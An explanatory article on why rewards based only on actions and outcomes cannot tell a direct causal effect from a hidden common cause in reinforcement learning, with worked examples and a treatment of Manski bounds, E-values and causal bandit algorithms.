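# Why outcome-only reward cannot distinguish a direct causal effect from a hidden common cause in reinforcement learning

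## What does an agent learn from when it sees only actions and rewards?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns what to do by trial. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that scored well. This method has a problem familiar from observational studies. An action and a good result can go together because the action causes the result, or because something the agent never observes causes both. Someone who takes vitamins and stays well may be healthy because of the vitamins, or because she has a comfortable income that pays for vitamins and for other things that keep her well. A reward that depends only on the action and the result is the same in both cases. The difference matters when the agent acts on what it has learned, because taking more vitamins will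 improve health only in the first case.

### The bandit and its reward

The simplest reinforcement learning problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. The agent makes the same decision repeatedly. In each round it chooses an action X from a short list, observes an outcome Y and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, which may always pick the same action or give each action some probability. A basic learning method keeps a running average of the reward for each action. After the nth reward r from an action, the agent changes its estimate Q for that action by (r − Q)/n. It then favours the actions with higher averages but still tries the others occasionally, because an average over few rounds can be inaccurate.

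*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates a bandit problem with a clinic. Patients with a chronic disease arrive one at a time, a physician gives each of them treatment 0 or treatment 1 (X), and the patient recovers or does not (Y). The book defines a reward function as a mapping from the values of some of the observed variables to a number. An outcome-only reward depends only on the action and the outcome, and not on the physician's reasons for choosing the treatment. It might be one point per recovery, perhaps minus the price of the drug.

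Developers train language models on the same kind of reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward depends on whether the model's final answer passes a check, such as a comparison with a known solution. The reasoning trace, the steps the model writes before its answer, is not rewarded directly. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) defines this reward as a function of only the given answer and the correct answer, so a sound trace and a faulty one receive the same reward if they lead to the same answer.

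### Whose actions are in the data

An agent need not learn from its own actions. The behaviour policy is the rule that chose the actions in the data, and it can be almost anything: *Learning from the Test* (2026) lists random exploration, fixed rules, expert demonstrations and agents that someone trained earlier. In online learning the agent supplies its own data. It acts on its current policy, improves the policy with what it observes, and acts again. In offline learning it gets a fixed record of earlier actions, often another agent's, and, as the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the problem, it has no further contact with the environment. Hospitals and makers of self-driving cars have an obvious interest in the second arrangement, because trial and error on patients or in traffic is dangerous. (The literature also speaks of "off-policy" learning. Some authors mean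 offline learning by it, others any learning from data that a different policy produced, including data the agent is still collecting.)

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an offline learner does not know what would have followed the actions that nobody took, and cannot try them to find out. Another problem arises when the behaviour policy used information that is missing from the record. In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) describe a driving program that learns from human demonstrations. The record holds the speeds and positions of the surrounding cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver also watched. The tail light influenced both how he used the accelerator and whether an accident followed, so it is a common cause of action and outcome that is hidden from the program.

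### Two rival graphs

Causal graphs make the two explanations precise. A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect, and no path along the arrows returns to the variable where it started. Three variables are enough here: the action X, the outcome Y, and a variable C that the agent does not observe.

In the first graph, X → Y, the action X has a direct effect on the outcome Y, so setting X differently changes the chances of Y, and C plays no part. In the second graph, X ← C → Y, C affects both X and Y, but X has no effect on Y. C is then a hidden common cause, often called a latent or unobserved confounder. Either graph can produce an association, which means that P(Y|X), the chance of the outcome among the rounds with a given action, differs from P(Y), its chance over all rounds.

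A graph records which variables influence which, but not how strongly or in what way. For that one needs a structural causal model, which has four parts: background variables U that the model does not explain, the variables V that it does explain, one equation for each variable in V, and a probability distribution over U. Each equation gives a variable from its direct causes and its share of the background noise. Nature draws the noise, the equations do the rest, and the result is a probability for every combination of X and Y. With independent noise terms U_C, U_X and U_Y, the two graphs correspond to these equations:

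| | Direct effect, X → Y | Hidden common cause, X ← C → Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variable | none needed | C ← U_C |
| Action | X ← f(U_X) | X ← f(C, U_X) |
| Outcome | Y ← g(X, U_Y) | Y ← g(C, U_Y) |

The arrow in an equation means "takes its value from", so it has a direction, unlike an equals sign. Bareinboim and colleagues count hidden causes among the background variables and leave them out of their diagrams, so a dashed line with two arrowheads between X and Y represents C. In these diagrams, an arrow from X to Y means that X may influence Y, and a missing arrow rules that influence out.

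Nothing prevents an environment from having both features at once, a direct effect and a hidden common cause. The clinic is such a case.

### Seeing and doing

People who went to the doctor this week are more likely to be ill than people who did not, but sending a healthy person to the doctor does not make him ill. Schulte and Poupart, who take the example from Judea Pearl's book *Causality* (2000), express this in symbols by writing that P(Illness|Visit) is far greater than P(Illness|do(Visit)), which equals P(Illness).

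Illness usually comes before a doctor's visit and prompts it, which would be an arrow from Y to X. The example has a hidden common cause if X is a visit today, Y is an illness that is evident next week, and C is an infection already under way. The infection causes the first symptoms, which send the person to the doctor, and it also causes next week's illness.

The expression do(X = x) means replacing the equation for X in the structural causal model with the constant x, while leaving every other equation and the distribution of the noise unchanged. The probability of Y in this altered model is the interventional probability P(Y|do(X = x)). It is the chance of the outcome when someone sets the action from outside, regardless of what would normally have caused it. In the example of the doctor's visit, the intervention removes the equation by which infections lead people to see the doctor. Infections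 remain as common as before and lead to illness as often as before, so the people sent to the doctor fall ill at the same rate as the whole population.

Replacing the equation for X with X = x gives P(Y|do(X = x)) for each graph in the table. Under a hidden common cause, X does not appear in the equation for Y, so the replacement leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, and P(Y|do(X = x)) = P(Y). Under a direct effect, X and Y have no common cause, so Y has the same distribution whether x occurs naturally or is set by intervention, and P(Y|do(X = x)) = P(Y|X = x). The two graphs therefore predict different results from an intervention on X even where they predict the same observations.

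When an environment has both a direct effect and a hidden common cause, observation can mislead about the direction of the effect as well as its size. Bareinboim and colleagues model the clinic as follows. The hidden variable U is the patient's age, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The physician prescribes treatment 1 to everyone below 0.8 and treatment 0 to the oldest fifth. A patient recovers if U < 0.4 − ΔX, where X is the treatment and Δ is a number between 0 and 0.4. If Δ is 0.2, patients recover below age 0.4 on treatment 0 but only below age 0.2 on treatment 1, so treatment 0 is better.

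An agent that only reads the clinic's files will find the opposite. Everyone on treatment 0 is older than 0.8, and none of them recovers, while a quarter of those on treatment 1 recover (0.2 out of 0.8). The do-operator replaces the physician's rule with a constant, which reverses the comparison. The recovery rate would be 40% if everyone had treatment 0 and 20% if everyone had treatment 1. If the agent averages the rewards in the files, it will choose the worse treatment, and more of the same files will only make it more confident.

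### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into a three-level hierarchy. The first level, association, covers what we can infer about one thing from seeing another, such as a disease from a symptom. The second, intervention, covers what will happen if we do something, such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. The third, the counterfactual, covers what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache.

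*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) places reinforcement learning on the second level in its table of the hierarchy, and ordinary learning from data on the first. That placement suits an agent that runs its own experiments, but it suits the reader of the clinic's files much less well, because he has a second-level question (which treatment should I give?) and only first-level data. The paper also proves that data from one level almost always leave questions on higher levels open unless one adds assumptions.

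A quantity is identifiable if the available kind of data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. Any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same data must then give the quantity the same value. Bareinboim (2025) describes causal inference as a procedure that takes a question, a set of assumptions and some data, and returns whether the answer can be computed from the assumptions and data. If a quantity is not identifiable, collecting more records of the same kind will not determine it, however many are added.

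Identifying a causal effect requires both data and assumptions. If we know that no hidden common cause exists and that X precedes Y, then P(Y|do(X)) is identifiable from passive records because it equals P(Y|X). Without the first assumption, identifiability is no longer guaranteed. Assumptions without data are also insufficient. In the clinic, changing the recovery rule to U < 0.4 + ΔX makes treatment 1 the better choice without changing the causal diagram. We can also ask whether the graph itself is identifiable, meaning that only one graph is consistent with the data and the assumptions.

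### Reichenbach's principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the choice between the two graphs in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. In a passage quoted in Hofer-Szabó's *The Common Cause Principle*, he observed that if both lamps in a room go out at once, we look for a burned-out fuse rather than suppose that two bulbs failed together by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) states the general principle that when two events A and B occur together more often than they would by chance, so that P(A and B) > P(A)P(B), then A causes B, B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. In the last case, C must make each of them more likely and must also "screen off" one from the other, which means that once we know whether C occurred, learning that A occurred does not change the probability of B.

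Reichenbach's own example was a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is bad on one night in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is bad and 0.1 if it is not. Each is then ill on 17% of nights, and both are ill on 7.3%, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. These figures imply that when the leading lady is ill, the leading man is ill 43% of the time. But if someone made her ill by giving her an emetic, his chance of illness would stay at 17%. This is P(Y|do(X)), where X is her illness and Y is his, in a graph with a common cause and no direct effect.

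Philosophers dispute how widely the principle applies. Entangled particles in quantum mechanics appear to violate it. The principle also requires A and B to be properly distinct events. For example, a dart that lands in a small region of the board also lands in any larger region around it, and no cause need screen off one event from the other. Neither exception does much to help an agent with an ordinary action and outcome.

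Schulte and Poupart note that rewards come after actions and so cannot cause them, which rules out the second of Reichenbach's three possibilities. The action may still affect the reward directly, share a hidden common cause with it, or both. Chang and Geng offer a theorem on choosing between these explanations in reinforcement learning, but the question can be stated without their formalism. It is whether an agent can determine from rewards alone which causal graph describes its environment.

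## Why do a direct effect and a hidden common cause produce the same rewards?

Rewards alone cannot determine the causal graph if two environments, one with a direct effect and one with only a hidden common cause, give every combination of action and outcome the same probability. Two coin-tossing models do this, and the same idea extends to any environment with one action and one outcome.

### Two models with the same table

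In model A, a fair coin toss sets the action X to 1 or 0. X directly affects the outcome Y, which is 1 with probability 0.8 if X = 1 and 0.2 if X = 0.

In model B, the fair coin sets C, which the agent does not observe. X copies C, and Y is 1 with probability 0.8 if C = 1 and 0.2 if C = 0. X has no effect on Y. In the vitamin example, C would be a comfortable income. Half the population has one, and all of them take vitamins while nobody else does. Of those with a comfortable income, 80% stay well, compared with 20% of everyone else.

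In model A, X and Y are both 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. In model B, they are both 1 only if C is 1 and Y then comes out as 1 too, which again has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The other three combinations work in the same way, so one table describes both models:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The models differ once someone sets X from outside. In model A, Y depends on X as before. In model B, X no longer copies C, but C remains a fair coin, so Y = 1 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, whatever the value of X.

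| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y=1 \| X=1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(Y=1 \| X=0) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| P(Y=1 \| do(X=0)) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Suppose the reward r(X, Y) is one point when Y = 1, minus a penalty of 0.1 when X = 1. In both models, the average reward is then 0.7 after X = 1 and 0.2 after X = 0. Another formula based only on X and Y could give different averages, but they would still be the same in A and B because both models generate each pair (X, Y) with the same probability.

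### A common cause for every table

The same argument works for any probabilities, not only 0.8 and 0.2. Let P(x, y) be any joint distribution of actions and outcomes, with any number of possible values. Let C be a pair (x, y) drawn from this distribution, and let X be its first entry and Y its second. X and Y then have the joint distribution P(x, y). But the equation for Y does not contain X, so P(Y|do(X = x)) = P(Y) for every x. The graph X ← C → Y can therefore produce every joint distribution that a direct effect can.

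A model with the graph X → Y can also produce any table, by drawing X from P(X) and then Y from P(Y|X). The two graphs are therefore compatible with exactly the same tables, so no table is evidence against either.

The pair construction is a special case of a result in the philosophy of probability. Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, proved that two-valued variables have a common cause in Reichenbach's sense, a variable that screens them off from one another, if and only if they have a joint probability distribution. Their proof gives the hidden variable a different value for each combination of the observed variables' values. The hidden variable therefore determines every observed variable, so no correlation remains once its value is fixed. Suppes (1988), in *Probabilistic Causality in Space and Time*, states the theorem for random variables in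 general. Some sets of quantum measurements have no joint distribution, but X and Y always have one when an agent records them together in every episode.

Suppes and Zanotti concede that their hidden variable is artificial and that this severely limits its scientific interest. A cause that simply lists the action and the outcome explains very little. But even an artificial rival model makes the effect unidentifiable, and less contrived common causes can also imitate a direct effect. For two normally distributed variables with a positive correlation ρ, Suppes and Zanotti construct a common cause that has a correlation of √ρ with each of them and determines neither.

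The same method works for models A and B. X and Y have a correlation of 0.6 in the table, and √0.6 is about 0.775. Let C be a fair coin again, and let X and Y each independently match C with probability 0.887, so each has a correlation of 0.775 with C. Both match C with probability 0.787 and both differ from it with probability 0.013, so X and Y still agree 80% of the time and the table is unchanged. In this noisy version of model B, income makes people more likely to take vitamins and to stay well, but it doesn't fully determine either.

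Knowing that the outcome came after the action does not help either. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that for any joint distribution of finitely many two-valued variables, and any order in time, some model fits both and contains no causal effects. The paper then alters that model to produce an effect without changing the observed distribution.

We can apply this alteration to the table above, starting with the pair construction, in which Y would be the same whatever X was. X and Y are both 1 in 40% of episodes. We change the model so that Y would have been 0 in these episodes if X had been 0. The observations stay the same, since X was 1 in all of them. But P(Y=1|do(X=0)) falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while P(Y=1|do(X=1)) remains 0.5. The altered model has a hidden common cause and a direct effect of 0.4, which lies between the 0.6 of model A and the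 zero of model B. With two-valued variables, the table sets some limits on the effect but still allows a wide range of values.

### The linear case

When X and Y are continuous, even those limits can disappear. The standard example is a linear model with normally distributed noise:

X ← αC + U_X

Y ← βX + γC + U_Y

Here β is the direct effect, the change in Y when someone raises X by one unit. The coefficients α and γ are the influence of the hidden cause on X and on Y. Let C have a variance of 1, and let all the variables have a mean of zero. The covariance of X and Y is then

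cov(X, Y) = β var(X) + αγ

The first term comes from the direct effect and the second from the common cause. An agent that observes only X and Y can estimate the left-hand side and var(X), but one equation does not determine both β and αγ. Suppose X and Y each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.6. Then β could be 0.6 with no confounding, 0 with αγ = 0.6, or −1 with αγ = 1.6. In the last case, raising X lowers Y even though high values of X and Y tend to occur together.

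Each of these models must also give Y the right variance. This requires that the noise U_Y have the variance

1 − 0.36 − (0.6 − β)²(1/α² − 1)

which must not be negative. For any β at all, we can satisfy the requirement by choosing α close enough to 1, so that C accounts for nearly all the variation in X. With β = −1, for instance, α = 0.95 and γ = 1.68 leave a noise variance of about 0.36. The two variances and the covariance determine the whole joint distribution of X and Y when the variables are normal with mean zero. All these models therefore agree on every observable quantity, and β can be any number, positive or negative.

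### What more episodes add

Suppose an agent has to infer whether model A or model B generated a record of independently drawn episodes. The likelihood of a model is the probability of the record under that model. If the record has four episodes, in which (X, Y) is (1, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), both models have a likelihood of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.0064, so the ratio of their likelihoods is 1. Each new episode multiplies both likelihoods by the same entry of the table, so the ratio stays 1 however many episodes are added.

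By Bayes' rule, the odds of A against B after seeing the record are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is 1 because the record is equally probable under A and B, so someone who starts out thinking A is three times as probable as B will still think so however long the record grows.

Real hypotheses are usually vaguer than A and B. A researcher may suspect a direct effect without knowing how strong it is. Each graph then has a prior distribution over tables, and its likelihood is the average of the tables' likelihoods, weighted by that prior. If both graphs have the same prior over tables, the averages are equal and the odds again never change.

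The odds can move if the two graphs have different priors over the tables. Suppose the only candidate tables are the one above, in which X and Y agree 80% of the time, and a weaker one in which they agree 60% of the time. The researcher starts with even odds between the graphs. She thinks a direct effect would be equally likely to produce either table, but a hidden common cause would produce the stronger one only one time in ten. As episodes accumulate, she becomes certain of the stronger table, and her odds approach 0.5/0.1, or 5 to 1, in favour of a direct effect.

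The odds stay there. The factor of five comes from her prior opinion about how strong direct effects and hidden causes tend to be, applied to a table she now knows. She would have reached the same odds if the episodes had come from model B. In general, the likelihood ratio settles near the ratio of the two priors at the true table, so it leads to certainty only if one prior excluded that table from the start. A preference for simple models favours A because A has no hidden variable, but that preference is also a prior opinion, about the graphs, and enters the calculation in the same way.

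Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate how much reward an action brings rather than comparing graphs, but the argument applies to those estimates too. If the reward is Y itself, its running average over the record approaches 0.8 for X = 1 and 0.2 for X = 0, whichever model produced the record.

Policy-gradient methods change the policy in small steps that seem to raise the average reward. Consider a policy that chooses X = 1 with probability p. An agent that assumes the recorded averages will hold when it chooses X itself estimates its reward as 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p. The gradient, the rate at which this estimate rises with p, is 0.6, so the agent increases p until it always chooses X = 1. In model A this is correct, and the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8. In model B the reward averages 0.5 for every p, so the true gradient is zero. If choosing X = 1 also reduces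 the reward by 0.1, the agent in model B ends up losing 0.1 in every episode with no gain in return.

The rewards add no information to the record because they can be calculated from X and Y using the formula for r. A different formula would only assign different rewards to the same four combinations in the table. Given the same record and random seed, any algorithm will return the same policy for A and B. This applies to an existing record; an agent that chose X by its own coin tosses would collect different data in the two models.

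### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

In their paper on Pearl's hierarchy, Bareinboim and colleagues prove their result about the three levels, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, for any finite set of observed variables. For a particular model, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with that model on the lower level also agrees with it on the higher one. If intervention collapsed to association, we could work out the effects of all actions from passive records.

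According to the theorem, the structural causal models in which any level collapses to a lower one form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

The word "almost" is unnecessary for the problem of rewards. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that intervention never collapses to association, because every model has another with the same observational probabilities but different interventional ones. Ibeling and Icard prove the same result. The exceptions are all between intervention and counterfactuals. For example, in a fully deterministic model, experiments are enough to determine what would have happened otherwise. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) draws the same distinction.

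The proof for the two lower levels has two cases. If the observed variables depend on one another, a single hidden variable can generate them all, as in Suppes and Zanotti's construction. If they do not, one can add an effect that passive observation does not reveal. Suppose X (treatment) and Y (recovery) look like two independent fair coins, so that each of the four combinations has probability 0.25. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a model with these probabilities in which the treatment still affects recovery. It uses two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂. The patient receives the treatment if the coins match. He recovers if U₁ = 1, and also if he is treated while U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1. Without intervention, this last combination never occurs, because the patient goes untreated when the coins differ. If a doctor treated everyone, however, 75% would recover, compared with 50% if she treated no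 one.

Recording an additional variable does not necessarily help either. In another of the paper's examples, the record covers a drug, survival and one symptom, hypertension. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the others. In one model that fits the record, the drug is harmful on average, with survival at 25% if everyone took it and 40% if no one did. Substituting the equation for the drug into the equation for survival gives a second model, in which survival depends on the hidden factors behind the prescription and no longer on the drug itself. The probabilities of all three observed variables are the same in both models, but in the second, survival is about 44% whether or not anyone takes the drug.

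The difficulty persists in other settings. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how many bits it takes to describe the answers to observational and interventional questions. It identifies a family of models in which the description of the observational answers can stay at a constant length while that of the interventional answers grows as n², where n measures the size of the system. Infinite observational data do not close this gap. Grouping detailed variables into broader ones does not help either, since *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a version of the hierarchy theorem for such coarse descriptions. The problem arises even without chance, as in the deterministic models studied in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), which agree on everything in an individual history but disagree about what an intervention would have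 done.

The theorem guarantees that, in every model, passive data leave at least one interventional question unanswered, but it does not guarantee that they leave all such questions unanswered. The pair construction shows that P(Y|do(X)) is one of the unanswered questions when X and Y are associated. Bareinboim and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to look for suitable assumptions rather than to give up on causal inference.

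### Why faithfulness does not help

Researchers often assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent in the data only where the structure of the graph requires it, and never because two influences cancel exactly. The model with the two hidden coins violates this assumption because treatment and recovery are independent even though treatment affects recovery.

Faithfulness is a fairly mild assumption. Ibeling and Icard cite a result that, for any given graph, violations have measure zero under a smooth distribution of the model's parameters. Assuming faithfulness also often lets researchers recover parts of a causal graph from observational data on many variables.

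If X and Y are independent, faithfulness implies that neither a direct effect nor a hidden common cause connects them. But X and Y are associated in the table that models A and B share. From an association we can conclude only that they have some connection, and both graphs contain one. With just two observed variables, there is no other independence that could distinguish the graphs.

Model B is unfaithful if we count C among the variables. X copies C exactly, so once we know X, C gives no further information about Y, even though the graph has an arrow from C to Y. In the noisy version of model B, C does give further information about Y and the model is faithful, but the table is the same. Chang and Geng also assume faithfulness in their theorem, and they still conclude that an algorithm whose reward depends only on X and Y gets no signal from the reward that would rule out X → Y.

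### The conditions of the argument

The proof that the two graphs produce the same rewards relies on four conditions, and the rewards can differ if any one of these conditions fails.

- The agent observes only X and Y. A third variable can separate the graphs, although the hypertension example shows that it need not. In model B even a record of C would be useless, because C and X always have the same value.

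- The mechanisms can take any form. The pair construction lets C influence X and Y in any way whatever, and restrictions on this influence can exclude some tables. Suppes and Zanotti also considered common causes that act symmetrically, so that X and Y, coded as 1 and −1, have the same expected value for each value of C. As *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden Variable Theorems and Counterexamples* explains, such a cause exists only if the correlation of X and Y is not negative. If they usually disagreed, we could rule it out. The linear model likewise depends on normally distributed noise.

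- C affects the reward only through X and Y. If the reward for the vitamin taker also depended on her bank balance, it would be a measurement of her income as well as of her health. Rewards could then differ between episodes with the same action and outcome, and those differences would contain information that the table lacks.

- Whoever or whatever chooses the actions does not do so independently of C. In model B the association exists only because X copies C. If the agent tossed its own coin to choose X, each of the four combinations would have probability 0.25 in model B, while model A would still give 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. A few dozen episodes would usually be enough to tell the two models apart.

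## How far can the association narrow down the effect?

A record of actions and outcomes can rule out some sizes of effect, but it can't show whether the action has any effect. If 40% of a population took vitamins and stayed well, then at least 40% would stay well if everyone took them. The epidemiologist James Robins, in a 1989 paper on AIDS trials, and the economist Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, used this kind of reasoning to derive limits on the effect that hold whatever the hidden causes are.

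### Bounds without assumptions

In the table that models A and B share, half the people take vitamins, and 40% of the population both take them and stay well. If everyone took vitamins, nothing would change for the half who take them already, so that 40% would still stay well. The record contains no information about how the other half would do on vitamins. Perhaps none of them would stay well, or perhaps all of them would. So P(Y=1|do(X=1)) lies between 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. In general,

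P(X=1, Y=1) ≤ P(Y=1|do(X=1)) ≤ P(X=1, Y=1) + P(X=0)

By the same reasoning, P(Y=1|do(X=0)) is between 0.1 and 0.6. The average effect is P(Y=1|do(X=1)) − P(Y=1|do(X=0)), so it is between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This interval contains both model A's effect of 0.6 and model B's effect of zero.

For any table, the interval is exactly 1 wide, because the unknown parts of the two probabilities are P(X=0) and P(X=1), which add up to 1. Without data, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The data halve this range, as Tabarrok (2008) points out in *Manski Bounds*, but the interval always includes zero.

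To see why, we can divide people into four groups by how they would respond: those who would stay well with or without vitamins, those who would fall ill either way, those who would stay well only with vitamins, and those who would stay well only without them. The average effect is the share whom vitamins help minus the share whom they harm. Anyone whom vitamins help either takes them and stays well or goes without and falls ill, so X and Y are equal. For anyone whom vitamins harm, X and Y differ. The share helped is therefore at most P(X=Y), which is 0.8 here, and the share harmed is at most P(X≠Y), which is 0.2. But vitamins may also make no difference to anyone, with a hidden common cause producing the whole association. Even if X and Y were equal in every case, the average effect could be anything from 0 to 1, so we could rule out harm on average but not the possibility that vitamins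 have no effect.

Zhang and Bareinboim derive the same bounds by linear programming in *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*. They combine the four types of response with the two possible actions, which makes eight unknown shares. The table gives four equations for these shares, and the bounds are the smallest and largest values of P(Y=1|do(X)) consistent with these equations.

In the clinic where age determined both treatment and recovery, the worse treatment looks better in the files. The bounds on the effect of treatment 1 run from −0.6 to 0.4. They include the true value of −0.2, but they also include positive values, so we can't tell from them which treatment is better.

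| | Difference in the record | Bounds on the effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamins | 0.6 | −0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 in model A, 0 in model B |
| Clinic | 0.25 | −0.6 to 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Utah sentencing | 0.18 | −0.56 to 0.44 | unknown |

The last row comes from real data. Manski and the criminologist Daniel Nagin studied 13,197 juvenile offenders in Utah. Judges sent 11% of them to residential treatment, and 77% of that group reoffended within two years, compared with 59% of the others. Treatment may have increased reoffending, or judges may have chosen it for the offenders who were already most likely to reoffend.

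Manski and Nagin therefore considered two assumptions about the judges. For offenders with one earlier referral to the courts, the effect of treatment on reoffending lies between −0.03 and 0.26 if judges choose whichever sentence makes reoffending less likely, and between −0.65 and 0.07 if they send the worst offenders to treatment regardless. Manski and Nagin then also assumed that the district influences the sentence but not how well treatment works, which narrowed the first interval to 0.07 to 0.19 and the second to −0.59 to −0.08. The same records now imply that treatment increases reoffending if judges choose the sentence that makes it less likely, and reduces reoffending if they send the worst offenders to treatment. Tabarrok concludes that the results depend much more on the assumptions about sentencing than on the data.

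### Fisher's genotype and Cornfield's reply

The bounds allow for any hidden cause, including one that completely determines both the action and the outcome. Few real causes are that strong, so it helps to calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to produce an association by itself. Epidemiologists first calculated this in the dispute over smoking.

By the late 1950s several large studies had found far more lung cancer among smokers than among non-smokers. Ronald Fisher, the statistician who had made randomised experiments standard practice, objected that nobody had assigned people to smoke at random. He proposed that a genotype might both incline people to smoke and make them prone to lung cancer, which is the graph X ← C → Y. He cited twin data in which about half the fraternal pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, but only about a quarter of the identical pairs did.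 The data supported an arrow from genes to smoking, but not the arrow from the same genes to cancer, which his explanation also needed.

Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues replied in 1959, in *Smoking and Lung Cancer*. Suppose that smoking has no effect and that the genotype accounts for everything. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry it and p₀ the share of non-smokers who do. Carriers develop lung cancer at a rate r₁, and other people at a lower rate r₀. The ratio of the smokers' risk to the non-smokers' risk is then

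(p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₀) / (p₀r₁ + (1 − p₀)r₀)

If only carriers develop cancer, r₀ is zero and the risk ratio equals p₁/p₀. Any cancer among non-carriers adds cases to both groups and brings the ratio closer to 1, so it can never exceed p₁/p₀. Smokers had roughly nine times the risk of non-smokers, so the genotype would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Even if every smoker carried it, no more than one non-smoker in nine could.

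Fisher was right to think that such genes might exist. In 2008 three research groups linked variants in a region of chromosome 15 to both smoking and lung cancer. But each copy of a variant raises the odds of lung cancer by only about 30%, far too little to account for a ninefold risk.

### The E-value

Cornfield's condition concerns only the link between the hidden cause and the action. The link to the outcome must be strong too. Let a be the number of times more common the hidden cause is among people who take the action, and let b be the factor by which it multiplies the chance of the outcome. If the action has no effect, the risk ratio in the data can be at most ab/(a + b − 1). Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding used this result in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (2017) to define the E-value, the smallest strength that would suffice if both links were equally strong. Setting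 a = b and solving for the observed risk ratio RR gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the vitamin example, 80% of people who take vitamins stay well, compared with 20% of those who don't, so the risk ratio is 4 and the E-value is 4 + √12, or about 7.5. A hidden cause of this strength can reproduce the table. Suppose everyone who takes vitamins has a comfortable income, as do 13.4% of those who don't take them. Of people with a comfortable income, 80% stay well, compared with 10.7% of everyone else. Then 20% of those who don't take vitamins stay well, as in the table, even though vitamins have no effect.

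One link can be weaker than 7.5 if the other is stronger, but neither can be weaker than the risk ratio itself. Model B is at this limit. Income multiplies the chance of staying well by only 4, but a is infinite because nobody without vitamins has a comfortable income. For a ninefold risk, as with smoking, the E-value is about 17.5.

An E-value is calculated from the table alone, so it is the same in models A and B and cannot be used to choose between them. It becomes evidence only when combined with knowledge of how strong hidden causes are in the field. Someone who knows that income at most doubles the chance of staying well can reject income as the sole explanation of a fourfold difference. That knowledge has to come from other studies that measured income. It also has to cover all the hidden causes together, because income, diet and exercise combined may have a much stronger effect than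 any one of them. An agent that has seen only actions and outcomes has no such knowledge, although its designer might.

### Clipping a bandit's estimates

An agent that is allowed to experiment can use the assumption-free bounds to avoid some trials. UCB ("upper confidence bound"), a common bandit algorithm, adds an uncertainty margin to each action's average reward and picks the action with the highest total. An action's margin shrinks as the agent tries it more often. Zhang and Bareinboim first compute causal bounds from another agent's records, then cap each action's total at its causal upper bound.

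In one simulation, two actions succeeded 66% and 36% of the time. The learner had 5,000 records from an agent that could see a relevant variable the learner could not. These records bounded the success rate between 0.03 and 0.76 for the better action and between 0.21 and 0.51 for the worse one. Because the worse action's success rate could not exceed 0.51, the learner stopped trying it once its total for the better action stayed above that value. Its cumulative regret over 5,000 rounds, the reward it lost compared with always choosing the better action, averaged 0.47. The same algorithm without the bounds lost 17.97. A third version, which treated the recorded averages as if they were effects, lost 1,499.70. That is almost exactly 0.3 per round, the difference between the two success rates, so it chose the worse action nearly every time.

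This case was favourable because the upper bound for the worse action lay below the true success rate of the better one. When the upper bound is not below that rate, the clipped algorithm has no better guarantee than the ordinary one, and Zhang and Bareinboim prove that no reasonable algorithm can improve on that guarantee. In a different task, where both actions had bounds of 0 to 0.61, clipping brought no benefit (regret was 23.70 with it and 22.51 without). Bounds from a table of X and Y can never eliminate an action before the first trial. The upper bound for one action would have to be lower than the lower bound for the other, and the interval for the effect would then exclude zero, which it never does.

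*On Under-exploration in Bandits with Mean Bounds from Confounded Data* (Sharma, Basu and colleagues, 2021) also uses the lower bounds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some action is sure to average at least 0.9, the best action must average at least 0.9 too, so its rewards vary little. The agent can then explore every action less with little risk of missing the best one. The paper's motivating example is a stroke drug that works well within three hours of the first symptoms. Hospital records that omit the time from first symptoms to treatment would make the drug look better than it is for patients who live far from a hospital.

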